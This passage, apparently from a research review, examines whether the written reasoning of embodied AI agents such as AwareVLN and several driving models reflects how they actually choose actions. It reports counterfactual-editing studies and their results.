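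This suggests a readable account of the failure, in which the agent mistakes the wrong rooms for later stages of the instruction. But attention does not fully explain the decision to stop. Deleting the oldest 40 per cent of images shifted the value back by only 0.026 on average, yet the agent then moved instead of stopping in 60 per cent of cases. The old images must also influence that choice in a way this measure does not capture.

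### Written reasoning as an explanation

AwareVLN's written reasoning looks like a set of rules because it gives a situation, such as having reached the kitchen, and a next step. It would count as the agent's rules only if it matched how the agent chooses its moves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates this property, *faithfulness*, from whether the reasoning improves performance, since reasoning can help an agent without describing how the agent works.

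AwareVLN's training gives little assurance that its written reasoning reflects its own computation. Another model, Qwen-VL-Max, wrote the example texts, using information from the simulator about rooms and progress. For wrong turns, it also saw images of the later correction. AwareVLN therefore learned to write what a well-informed observer would say about a journey, and nothing in the training compares that text with AwareVLN's computation.

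Researchers have tested faithfulness more directly in driving models that write their reasoning before planning a path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained one model with reasoning and one without, which scored 92.4 and 92.6 out of 100 for driving in simulation. Replacing the first model's written decision with an incompatible one from another scene lowered its score only to 92.2. In a related model, the researchers swapped left and right in the car's recorded past movement. The planned path switched sides, but the text still gave reasons for the original direction in every case they inspected. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the plan comes mainly from the car's past motion and current state.

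Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a more varied picture in four published models. They edited each model's reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved, beyond the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. To put the result on a common scale, they divided it by the effect of blanking the cameras. Three of the models drove on the same set of recordings:

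| Model | Effect of a contrary decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path ends on the side the text states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

The 19 per cent figure is not negligible, because blanking every camera is a drastic change. Removing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning barely changes its path, but false reasoning can send it off course. Replacing its decision with a contrary one moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing the decision did.

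The last column shows why prediction and influence need separate tests. AutoVLA's text predicts the direction of its path well, and was right in 187 of 202 scenes on a second set of recordings, but editing the text has a limited effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, so the text and the path may agree because both follow that instruction. Alpamayo-1.5 reacts more strongly to edited text, but its own text predicts left or right no better than chance. The test may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, because many of its statements describe small movements within a lane, and a car that edges right on a road that bends left still ends up on the left.

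Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so the text does depend on the camera images, but the planned path did not always change to match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to edge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its reasoning described edging left, but the planned path was almost the same as before.

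None of these studies edits the reasoning of a navigation agent. AwareVLN would be a good agent to test this way, because the last text it wrote is part of its input at every later step. A researcher could change "I have passed the kitchen" to "I have not reached the kitchen" and see whether the agent looks for the kitchen again. *GroundingVLN* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that free-form reasoning can describe things that are not in the image. It attaches image coordinates to each reasoning step, so a reader can check the description against the image, but not whether the agent's move depended on that description.

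Even if AwareVLN's reasoning were faithful, it would leave much of the agent's behaviour unexplained. With its normal camera, the agent writes reasoning in only about 12 per cent of calls. In the others, it outputs movements with no explanation of their own, often several in a row after a single plan. "Go through the door on the right" does not specify when to turn by 15 degrees or how close to pass to the frame, so the weights still determine those choices.
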